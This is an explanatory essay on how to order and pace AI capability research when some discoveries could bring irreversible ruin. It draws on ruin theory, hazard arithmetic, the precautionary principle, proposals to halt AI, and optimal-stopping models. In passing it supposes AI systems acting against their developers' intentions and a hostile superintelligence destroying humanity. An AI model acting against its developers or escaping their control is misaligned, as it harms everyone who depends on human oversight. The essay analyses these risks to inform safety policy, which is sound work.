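# Ordering and Pacing Research When Some Discoveries Cannot Be Undone: Ruin Theory and AI Capability Research

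## What makes a discovery irreversible, and why order and pace matter

Most mistakes in research can be corrected. A company can withdraw a drug that turns out to harm patients, and engineers can stiffen a bridge that sways. But in a few lines of research, one serious mistake might kill everyone or permanently leave humanity without control of its own future. Some leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) think their field is one of them. This raises the practical question of which discoveries in capability research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful, should come first and how quickly the others should follow.

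The tools for this problem come from fields that have little contact with each other. Insurance mathematicians have a theory of how firms go bankrupt, called ruin theory. Statisticians study when to stop waiting and act. Economists have built growth models in which new technology can also end the economy. Philosophers supplied the picture that most of the discussion starts from.

### The urn of inventions

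In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is an idea, discovery or invention, and it cannot be put back once drawn, because "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." White balls are beneficial, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with good. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

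The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition is roughly the world as it is now, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everybody condemns, and no dependable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary so much that a few people would wreck civilization even at great cost to themselves.

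Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. This threshold is well short of extinction, and a civilization might recover from an event near it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Knowledge that stays, and ruin

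The urn covers two rather different kinds of permanence, and it helps to pull them apart.

One reason a discovery can be irreversible is that knowledge is permanent. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If a government had banned nuclear physics, thousands of idle physicists would have tried to guess why. Spies and careless employees would have leaked the answer, and scientists abroad would have found it for themselves. Even a civilization that collapsed and forgot the method would find it again once it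 resumed nuclear physics.

Here, an irreversible discovery is one that changes the risks a civilization faces and cannot be taken back. It need not be a catastrophe. The discovery of fission changed the level of danger people live with and led to arsenals that peaked at about 70,000 warheads, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Later inventions can offset such a danger, and Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as closing when an affordable defence arrives. But the civilization then needs that defence for as long as the knowledge lasts.

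The other kind is ruin. Mathematicians call a state absorbing if a process can enter it but never leave. Ruin means entering an absorbing state that ends the process people care about, such as bankruptcy for an insurer, or extinction or permanent loss of control for a civilization.

Nuclear weapons research provides a possible example. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the scientists on the American bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed their result. Nine years later, scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo test would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. Bostrom points out that the error could instead have been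 in the earlier calculation about a self-sustaining reaction.

Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), counts that first test as the first human-made existential risk, even though physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, because people have to decide on the probabilities they hold at the time. Societies learned to handle epidemics, car accidents and famines by suffering them, repairing the damage and adjusting. Bostrom explains that this approach fails for existential risks because nobody is left to adjust after ruin.

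### The arithmetic of hazard

The models of these dangers all use the *hazard rate*, which is the chance of ruin per unit of time, given that ruin has not happened yet. The hazard rate added up over time is the *cumulative hazard*, H. The probability of surviving the whole period is e^(−H), where e is about 2.718, so the probability of ruin is 1 − e^(−H). The formula is exponential because the hazard in each short interval removes a fraction of the remaining chance of survival.

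The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works a simple case. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and 1 − e^(−0.12) is about 11%. It falls slightly short of 12% because a civilization that ends in March cannot end again in June. A hazard of 1% a month may sound tolerable. Left running, it is not:

| Time at 1% a month | Cumulative hazard H | Probability of ruin |
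|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.12 | 11% |
| 5 years | 0.6 | 45% |
| 10 years | 1.2 | 70% |
| 50 years | 6 | 99.8% |

The conversion also works backwards. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a worked example with a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months of AI development at full speed. Gan converts that to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, or an average of nearly 8% a month. The 75% is an unmeasured judgment, but anyone who believes it is committed to that monthly average too.

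Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that survival over an unlimited future is possible only if the cumulative hazard stays finite. A constant hazard, however small, makes eventual ruin certain, and so does a hazard that falls too slowly. Suppose the hazard is 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. The yearly hazard shrinks toward zero, but the sum grows without limit, so ruin is certain, though it may take an extraordinarily long time. If the hazard instead falls to a quarter of 1% in the second year, a ninth of 1% in the third, and so on, the sum never exceeds about 0.016, and the chance of surviving forever is about 98%.

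### State risk and step risk

A civilization can face two kinds of risk, a distinction that the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk accumulates for as long as the civilization stays in a given condition. For example, if we cannot deflect asteroids, one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition and generally does not depend on how long the move takes. The usual example is the creation of the first superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than the best human minds in almost every field.

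McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treats AI as purely a step risk. In his account, the danger spikes when the first superintelligence arrives and then stops growing, because either the catastrophe has happened or a well-behaved superintelligence can prevent all the others. His argument depends heavily on the superintelligence having that ability. Gan's model includes both state and step hazards. The state hazard is that a given AI system might act against its developers' intentions in any month it is in use. The step hazard comes from training a stronger system with unknown properties, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast.

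Whether slowing down reduces risk depends on how the extra time is used, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a planned advance in AI carries a total step hazard of 0.10, and the systems in use along the way carry a state hazard of 0.2% a month. Over 18 months the cumulative hazard is 0.136, or a 12.7% chance of ruin. If the same advance takes 36 months and nobody does anything useful with the extra time, the cumulative hazard is 0.172, or a 15.8% chance of ruin. If safety research in the additional 18 months halves the step hazard, the chance of ruin is 11.5%, a little lower than at the original speed.

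### Order and pace are separate decisions

Order is the sequence in which researchers make discoveries, and pace is how quickly they get through the whole sequence. Calls to "slow down" often confuse the two.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a technique for engineering dangerous pathogens creates a 1% chance of ruin each month until there is a vaccine technology that fully protects against them. If the technique arrives a year before the vaccine, the civilization faces an 11% chance of ruin in the gap. If the vaccine comes first, there is no gap. When the technique comes first, doubling the pace of all research shortens the gap to six months and lowers the chance of ruin to about 6%, so faster research is safer in this case. The change of pace would make no difference if all the danger lay in the single act of developing the technique.

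Trammell and Aschenbrenner separate pace from order in their basic model. They fix a path of technology and ask what happens when a civilization moves along it faster, but warn that speeding up or delaying particular technologies is a different question. Bostrom focuses more on order. He argues that even if humanity is bound to invent everything it can, the sequence still matters, and protective technologies should ideally arrive before the dangers they guard against. He calls this differential technological development.

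The original urn metaphor doesn't allow for that idea, since nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it. Bostrom therefore adds that the balls might have textures that hint at their colours, and that strings might tie some of them together, so that pulling one out drags others along. Some inventions also have to precede others, so a society is unlikely to use jet planes and flint axes side by side. Anyone hoping to change the order of discovery has to work within those limits.

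Real proposals can change the order of research, its pace, or both. Gan compares two pauses on a frontier AI laboratory (one that builds the most advanced systems). Under the first, the laboratory uses all its computing power to serve customers. This delays both capability and safety research, so it changes the pace but not the order. Under the second, the computing power taken from capability research goes to safety research. More protection then exists by the time the next system arrives, so the order changes as well.

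### Who decides

A laboratory makes some of these decisions when it divides its computing power. In Gan's full-speed scenario, half goes to capability research, 5% to safety research, and the rest to customers. A state can regulate that division or run its own project. But Bostrom suggests replacing the single hand in the urn with a crowd of prospectors, scuffling to reach in for gold, glory and citations. In that picture, the order and pace of discovery result from what the whole crowd does, and nobody chooses them.

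Bostrom shows how this can trap even a careful decision maker. Imagine that the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would burn off the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would settle the matter. Its leaders would presumably have wanted all of humanity to wait. But they had very little control over anyone else's pace, and they would have feared that Germany would not wait. Bostrom thinks it is unclear what they would have done, and that they might have gone ahead.

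Waiting for the danger to become obvious may not help much. Bostrom and van der Merwe note in *How vulnerable is the world?* that the superpowers spent the Cold War in fear of annihilation, yet the world has managed only limited disarmament. The time between seeing a new danger and needing the remedy could be far shorter than the decades the world has had to disarm.

### Why AI research raises the question now

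AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It adds that fully autonomous self-improvement, in which a system designs and builds its own successor, has not arrived and is not inevitable. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

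Code and completed tasks are not the same as progress, and OpenAI itself expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these measures. The better evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of 11 weeks of work by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with some 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

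Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of its earlier pace that can plausibly be attributed to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that the company has already crossed this threshold.

Because of this feedback, the pace of research depends on its order. A laboratory that builds a better AI researcher early speeds up all its later work. In Gan's scenario, research at the end of the 18 months goes ten times as fast as at the beginning for the same computing power. Capability therefore climbs slowly at first and very quickly near the end, when the systems are most dangerous and people have the least time to react. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.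 Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

### Five positions and four disputes

People who take the danger seriously still disagree about what to do. They hold roughly five positions:

- Refuse any gamble that could end in ruin, however large the prize, because no later gain can make up for it.
- Wait for as long as another month of delay removes more risk than it adds, and then go ahead.
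- Move quickly through the dangerous stage, since every month spent in it adds to the cumulative hazard.
- Change the order of inventions, so that protection arrives before the danger it guards against.
- Advance in small steps under a speed limit, and use what each step reveals to decide on the next.

Much of the disagreement is about four questions. The first is whether a civilization can learn which discoveries are fatal without making them. In a bandit problem (a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs), one learns about an option by trying it. The second is whether delay increases safety or mostly prolongs exposure to other dangers. The third is whether expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is the right guide when one of those outcomes is permanent. The fourth is whether anyone can control the order and pace of discovery when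 so many people are doing research.

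## The case for refusing gambles that could end everything: ruin theory

People routinely accept some risk of death in exchange for other goods, as when they drive to work or build bridges knowing that a few people will die. The first of the five positions, however, treats the survival of civilization as a condition that a plan must meet before anyone weighs its benefits, because every later benefit depends on someone being alive to enjoy it. On this view, a laboratory could not justify a serious chance of extinction by pointing to the diseases it would cure if all went well.

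The mathematics behind this view began with gamblers in the seventeenth century, and insurers took it over in the twentieth.

### Gambler's ruin

Suppose a gambler with k coins bets one coin at a time on a fair game and stops only when one side runs out. If the opponent starts with n coins, the gambler's chance of losing everything is n/(k + n). With 10 coins against 990, that is 99%, even though each bet is fair. Against an opponent with unlimited money it is 100%, because the opponent can never run out and the gambler's fortune keeps rising and falling until it reaches zero.

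The result changes if the gambler has an edge, so that the probability p of winning each bet is more than one half. Let r be the probability that the fortune ever drops one coin below its present level. This can happen if the gambler loses the next bet, which has probability 1 − p, or wins it and later drops two coins, which has probability p × r² because each one-coin drop has probability r. So r = (1 − p) + p × r². This equation has two solutions, 1 and (1 − p)/p. The smaller one applies because the fortune of a gambler with an edge drifts upwards and has some chance of never falling below its present level. A gambler who starts with k coins goes broke by dropping one coin k times, so the probability of ruin is ((1 − p)/p)^k.

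If a gambler wins each bet with probability p = 0.55, he goes broke 13% of the time when he starts with 10 coins and about 2% of the time when he starts with 20. If he starts with a single coin, he goes broke 82% of the time despite his edge. He needs a reserve as well as an edge, and without the edge a reserve only postpones ruin.

All this assumes that the bets stay the same size. A gambler might instead raise the stakes after every win and never lower them, so that ten losses in a row would always cause bankruptcy. At p = 0.55, the chance of losing any particular ten bets in a row is about 1 in 2,900, but if play never ends, such a run is certain to happen. A society is in the same position if its technology grows more dangerous as fast as its ability to absorb accidents improves.

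### The insurer's reserve

An insurance company is a gambler with the odds in its favor. The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg published a model of such a company in 1903, and the mathematician Harald Cramér began developing it further in the 1930s. According to *Notes on risk theory* (Martin-Löf and Sköllermo, 2011), this research later inspired the general theory of random processes.

In the Cramér–Lundberg model, the company starts with a reserve u and collects premiums at a constant rate c. Claims arrive at random, averaging λ a year, and their sizes vary around a mean of μ. The reserve at time t is u + ct minus all the claims so far, and ruin occurs when it first falls below zero. The company expects to pay out λμ a year, so it charges somewhat more, setting c = (1 + θ)λμ, where θ is the safety margin. If θ is 0.1, premiums exceed expected claims by 10%. *Rate of Convergence of the Probability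 of Ruin in the Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2019) notes that eventual ruin is certain without a positive margin, for much the same reason that it is certain in a fair game.

If the margin is positive and very large claims are rare enough, the probability of ruin, ψ(u), is at most e^(−Ru). Here R is the positive solution of λ(E[e^(RY)] − 1) = cR, where Y is the size of a claim and E means the average. *Singular Problems for Integro-Differential Equations in Dynamic Insurance Models* (2015) sets out the conditions for this result, known as Lundberg's bound.

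The reasoning behind the equation uses the quantity e^(−R × reserve), which is small when the company's reserve is large. Premiums lower this quantity and claims raise it, and the equation sets R so that these effects cancel on average. The quantity starts at e^(−Ru) and is above 1 at the moment of ruin, because the reserve is then negative. If the probability of ruin were greater than e^(−Ru), the quantity's average would have to rise above its starting value, which the choice of R rules out.

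For one common pattern of claims, the exponential distribution, the exact answer is known. Most exponential claims are small, and the chance of a claim above a given size shrinks by a constant factor with each further unit of size. The probability of ruin is then

ψ(u) = (1/(1 + θ)) · exp(−θu/((1 + θ)μ)),

which is the formula in *Confidence intervals of ruin probability under Lévy surplus* (2021) rewritten in terms of the margin. If the average claim is 1, it gives these results:

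| Starting reserve | Ruin with a 10% margin | Ruin with a 20% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 average claims | 37% | 16% |
| 20 average claims | 15% | 3% |
| 50 average claims | 1% | 0.02% |

The claim rate λ doesn't appear in the formula. If a company doubles its business, claims and premiums both arrive twice as fast, so ruin comes sooner if it comes at all, but it is no more likely.

An insurer can also run the calculation in reverse, as *On multivariate modifications of Cramer Lundberg risk model with constant intensities* (2018) describes. It chooses a probability of ruin it can tolerate, finds the R that Lundberg's bound requires, and then sets its premiums to match. With a reserve of 10 times the average claim, exponentially distributed claims and a tolerance of 5%, R has to be about 0.3, and the company needs a margin of about 43%. The company treats the tolerance as a fixed limit and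 does not weigh extra profit against a higher chance of ruin.

### When one claim is enough

Lundberg's bound fails when claims are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large claims are too common for the average of e^(RY) to be finite at any positive R. *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2026) notes that the classical theory does not apply in this case.

When claims are light-tailed, a company's ruin usually follows a long run of bad luck, but when they are heavy-tailed, a single enormous claim is usually responsible. *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) calls this the principle of a single big jump. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) shows that, for a large class of heavy-tailed claims and a large reserve u, the probability of ruin is approximately the area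 under the tail of the claim distribution beyond u, divided by θμ.

Suppose the average claim is still 1 and the margin 20%, but the chance that a claim exceeds x is now 1/(1 + x)². The probability of ruin with a reserve of u is then roughly 5/(1 + u). To bring it down to 1%, the company needs a reserve of more than 500 average claims, compared with 27 if claims were exponential. Cutting the probability further, to 0.1%, adds about 14 to the reserve for exponential claims but raises it to about 5,000 for heavy-tailed ones.

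### From insurers to civilizations

Most of the model carries over to civilizations. A civilization's reserve is its resilience: food stocks, spare hospital beds, working institutions, and people spread widely enough that no single disaster reaches them all. Accidents correspond to insurance claims, and the margin is the rate at which safety and recovery outpace the damage. A civilization with a healthy margin can suffer epidemics and industrial disasters and still end up further from ruin each century, and the formulas give it good odds of avoiding ruin.

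These results stop being encouraging if some accidents exceed any reserve. An insurer facing heavy-tailed claims can at least raise more capital, but no stock of food or hospital beds helps against an event that kills everyone. Suppose serious accidents occur at a rate λ, and a fraction q of them are fatal however resilient the civilization is. The fatal accidents alone produce a hazard rate of λq. This rate doesn't depend on the reserve or the margin, so the only way to lower it is to make such accidents rarer. With one serious accident a year, of which one in a thousand is fatal, the chance of ruin is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

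A fatal accident also doesn't have to be large. In the insurer's model a claim only reduces the reserve, but a real accident can also break the means of recovery. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives the example of NASA's Viking 1 lander on Mars, which engineers had designed to accept software updates by radio so that they could fix problems from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to improve its battery management. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive a correction.

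Insurers can also learn from past losses, which Martin-Löf and Sköllermo point out are a fair guide to future ones because insurance risks change slowly. An actuary can estimate λ and μ from thousands of old claims, but there is no comparable record of extinctions from which to estimate q.

### A finite total of risk

Surviving an unlimited future requires a finite cumulative hazard, and the same condition applies to a sequence of discoveries. Let the first carry a probability q₁ of ruin, the second q₂, and so on. The chance of surviving them all is (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)… Each factor 1 − q is at most e^(−q), so the product is at most e^(−(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + …)). If the risks add up without limit, this bound falls to zero, and so does the chance of survival. If their sum is finite and no single discovery is certain to be fatal, some chance of survival remains.

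Each discovery therefore has to be safer than the last, by enough to keep the sum of the risks finite. If the first discovery carries a 1% risk of ruin and each later one is 10% less risky than the one before, the risks add up to 0.10, and the chance of ruin over an endless sequence is about 9.5%. If each is only 1% less risky, the risks add up to 1, and the chance of ruin is about 63%. When the sum is infinite, halving every risk delays ruin but doesn't make it less likely in the very long run.

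For a finite number of discoveries, the condition becomes a limit on the cumulative hazard. Suppose a civilization expects to make 100 dangerous discoveries. If each carries a 1% risk of ruin, the total chance of ruin is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. To keep that chance under 5%, the cumulative hazard has to stay below 0.051, which allows about 0.05% for each discovery, or about one-twentieth of the 1% in the example.

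This arithmetic holds only if the risks are known and independent. If people are unsure whether a whole class of discoveries is dangerous, the total risk can be lower. Suppose there is an even chance that all 100 discoveries are harmless and an even chance that each carries a 2% risk. The average risk is still 1% per discovery, but the chance of ruin is 43% instead of 63%, because there is a 50% chance that none of the discoveries is dangerous. This is a reason not to call ruin certain, but it hardly justifies going ahead.

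### The precautionary principle

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) turn ruin theory into a rule for public policy. Under this rule, an action with a suspected risk of severe harm to the public at large "should not be taken in the absence of scientific near-certainty about its safety", and whoever proposes the action bears the burden of proof.

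They intend the rule for a narrow class of cases, where harm can spread through a whole system and cannot be reversed, and leave everything else to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They exempt nuclear power in small amounts, because an accident at one plant is terrible but local, and people have studied the dangers at length. But they apply the rule to genetically modified crops, since modified plants can breed with wild ones and spread beyond anyone's control.

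Taleb and colleagues' central argument is about repetition. Someone who takes a tiny risk of ruin as a one-off and survives has the same reasons to take another. Taleb and colleagues therefore conclude that policy should treat "any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable". At the risk in their example, one in ten thousand, a hundred gambles carry a 1% chance of ruin, and ten thousand carry 63%. It is fair to call ruin inevitable only if the gambles continue indefinitely and never get safer.

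Taleb and colleagues also respond to people who think the dangers are speculative. Doubt about a model means a wider spread of possible outcomes, which makes ruin more likely even when the average outcome stays the same. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve centred on a modest gain of 1, and ruin lies at −10. If the standard deviation is 2, the probability of ruin is about 1 in 50 million. If it is 4, the probability is about 1 in 340. So someone who distrusts the experts' models should want more caution. A record without disasters is also weak evidence of safety. Taleb and colleagues compare relying on it to calling Russian roulette safe because the last player survived. Showing with 95% confidence that a type of action carries a risk below 0.05% per trial would take about 6,000 trials without a disaster.

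The same paper also makes a much weaker argument that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and any probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. But if every non-zero chance of ruin were infinitely bad, a 1% chance would be exactly as bad as a 50% chance, and there would be no reason to prefer the safer of two risky plans. The rest of the case doesn't depend on infinite harm, because we can compare probabilities of ruin directly, as an insurer does.

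### The call for a halt

The best-known demand that humanity refuse the gamble on AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has three explicit premises, according to *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review in The Argument. The premises are that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail.

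Those premises make the danger close to certain, so Yudkowsky and Soares don't need the argument about small risks piling up. They share with ruin theory the claim that there is no second attempt. Yudkowsky compares building superintelligence to France's defence against Germany in 1940. French soldiers fought many separate engagements and could learn from each, but France had only one chance at the war as a whole, and it learned from the German advance through the Ardennes forest too late to use the lesson. He argues that engineers can likewise experiment on weaker AI systems as often as they like, but the first system capable of killing everyone will be a new situation. Commenters on his essay reply that the question is how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones.

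In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky calls for "a law against further escalation of AGI capabilities". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across all kinds of thinking.) He would confine the specialized chips that train and run large models to a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He rejects partial measures, arguing that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people but would only delay everyone's death slightly. This applies the earlier point about infinite sums to a hazard he thinks no modest reduction can make survivable.

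His colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty based on a lower estimate of the danger, which should make it easier to accept. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and call even that unacceptable. They argue that other industries, with nuclear power as the main example, take stringent precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Under the risk budget described above, a single 10% gamble is twice the total risk allowed by a civilization that wants to stay under 5%.

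A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. That is about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required, so the ban would cover models well below the frontier. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. The coalition would also limit research that makes training more efficient, since developers could otherwise use it to train more capable models without exceeding the cap. People could keep using existing AI systems.

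Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt might last for decades, and that it would forgo beneficial capabilities, give up the American lead, impose losses on industry and create some openings for authoritarian control. They think racing ahead is worse. That judgment depends on the probability of disaster, and someone who thinks disaster is a hundredth as likely as they do could reasonably conclude the opposite.

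People can support precaution without agreeing on that number, though. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the US Defense Department's Joint AI Center. Shanahan doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction, but he admits this may be a failure of his imagination and favours "prudent steps to guard against worst-case outcomes".

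### Does the rule forbid everything?

The obvious objection to a rule against ever risking ruin is that every option carries some risk, so the rule forbids them all and gives no guidance. Building advanced AI risks ruin, but so does refraining, since an asteroid or an engineered plague could end a civilization while it waits. Some people go further and argue that standing still is itself ruinous.

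Critics of refusing such gambles say that the same logic would stop anyone from crossing the road. Taleb and colleagues call this the paralysis fallacy. They reply that a pedestrian's death doesn't spread to other pedestrians, and that progress has always come from tinkering in which the mistakes stayed local. This answers the road example well, but it doesn't help with a choice between two options that both carry some risk to everyone. In such cases, they prefer removing the source of a danger to adding a new technology against it, and they compare accepting genetically modified crops for fear of famine to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. That comparison works only if there is a safe way out of poverty.

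A better reply is to read the rule as an insurer would. An insurer limits its total probability of ruin and then chooses which risks to take within that limit, because requiring a zero probability would mean writing no policies. A civilization with a 5% limit could accept five discoveries that each carried a 1% risk of ruin if the other 95 were safe, and it would choose the five that mattered most.

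A budget for total risk can also justify a gamble that a zero-risk rule would reject. Suppose 100 discoveries lie ahead, each with a 0.1% chance of ruin, for a total chance of about 9.5%. A protective technology would halve each of those risks, but developing it carries a 1% chance of ruin. Someone who refuses every gamble above some small size would turn it down, even though developing it would lower the total chance of ruin to about 5.8%.

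Even the advocates of a halt mostly fit this reading. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, but the standard he set for ending it was "not perfect safety". In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of the online supplement to their book, he and Soares write that they are "fully on board" with humanity building smarter-than-human AI eventually. They think the present risk is far above any sensible limit.

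Ruin theory does not determine how much risk of ruin is acceptable. An actuary can calculate the margin that keeps the chance of ruin below 5%, but someone has to choose the 5%, and for a civilization that means choosing on behalf of people who would choose differently. Laboratories also have to share one limit. If ten of them each allow themselves an independent 5% chance of ending the world, the combined chance is about 40%.

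A risk budget works only if somebody stops when it is used up. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that institutions can stop, which is one reason they oppose even a single international project to build superintelligence carefully. They write that the operators at Chernobyl went ahead with the test that destroyed the reactor after three earlier attempts had failed, and that NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after three delays. In both cases a fourth postponement would have been embarrassing. Two accidents are weak evidence for a general rule, but the managers of an AI project would face the same pressure to proceed, with far more money at stake, every time a safety test went badly.

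## The case for waiting only until waiting stops paying: optimal stopping

The second of the five positions is about when to stop waiting, which a limit on total risk doesn't determine. Suppose launching a superintelligence today would be too dangerous, but safety research makes a launch a little safer every year. That is a reason to wait, but wars, pandemics and ordinary deaths continue in the meantime, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might have prevented many of them.

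Mathematicians call the choice of when to take a final action an optimal stopping problem. A person selling a house faces this choice with every offer, because accepting it rules out a better one later. For a civilization, launching is the final action, while waiting leaves it free to launch later or keep waiting.

### The simplest model

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) credits a minimal version of the problem to Binder (2021). The only goal in Binder's model is to reach a safe future, in which a superintelligence that does what people want protects them from every other threat. Before the launch, other dangers such as engineered pandemics could prevent this, at a background hazard rate of m a year. At the launch, there is a probability p that the superintelligence is hostile and everyone dies. The model assumes that safety research lowers p at a steady rate g, though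 real research may be much less steady. Under this assumption, p after t years of waiting is p₀e^(−gt), where p₀ is the risk of launching today.

The chance of reaching the safe future is the chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds:

e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−gt))

Waiting changes both factors. Research raises the chance of a successful launch at a rate of gp a year, while the background hazard eats into the existing chance of success at a rate of m(1 − p) a year. Waiting pays while gp is larger than m(1 − p), and the best moment to launch is when the two are equal. Solving for p gives

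p = m/(m + g).

Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk, research lowers that risk at a rate of 10% a year, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. At first, a year of waiting raises the civilization's chance of survival by about 5 percentage points through research and lowers it by about 0.05 points through the background hazard. The civilization should launch when the launch risk has fallen to 1%, which takes about 39 years.

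A higher background hazard makes a riskier launch worthwhile. A government that feared a nuclear war might put the yearly hazard to its own survival at 1%, and would then want to launch once the risk of launching fell to 9%. Publishing a safety technique that cut this risk from 12% to 8% could therefore trigger a launch that humanity as a whole should have put off.

If research stops making progress, g is zero and the formula gives p = 1. The civilization should then launch at once, however great the risk, because a constant background hazard makes eventual ruin certain anyway. This makes sense only to someone who places no value on the time before ruin, which would average a thousand years at a hazard of 0.1% a year.

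### Counting only people alive today

Binder's model treats a launch in 39 years as no worse than an equally safe launch tomorrow, although billions of people would die in between. This fits an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, because a few decades hardly matter to the long future of a civilization. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile on this view if they make extinction less likely.

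In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. On this view, a person who dies of cancer a year before the launch loses as much as one who dies because the launch fails. The relevant hazard is the ordinary death rate, m₀, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, because people alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. This rate, m₁, is about 1/1,400 a year, so people could expect to live about another 1,400 years.

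For someone who is still alive, a successful launch is worth 1/m₁ years. Waiting adds gp/m₁ expected years per year through better safety, plus the year of ordinary life lived in the meantime. It costs m₀(1 − p)/m₁, because the person may die before the launch. Setting the gains equal to the cost gives

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + g).

With the same starting risk of 50% and the same 10% rate of progress, it is now best to launch once the risk has fallen to 19%, which takes about nine years. Subtracting m₁ makes little difference, since the threshold would be 20% without it. Nearly all the change comes from raising the hazard from 0.1% to 2.5%, which follows from the decision about whose losses to count.

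The two answers can be put side by side. These figures follow from the formulas, with a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes:

| | Launch now | Wait 9 years | Wait 39 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at launch | 50% | 19% | 1% |
| Chance that civilization is lost, from any cause | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Share of today's people who die before launch | 0% | 21% | 62% |
| Life expectancy of people alive today | 700 years | 900 years | 545 years |

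Two people could agree on every number in this table and still disagree by 30 years about the launch.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

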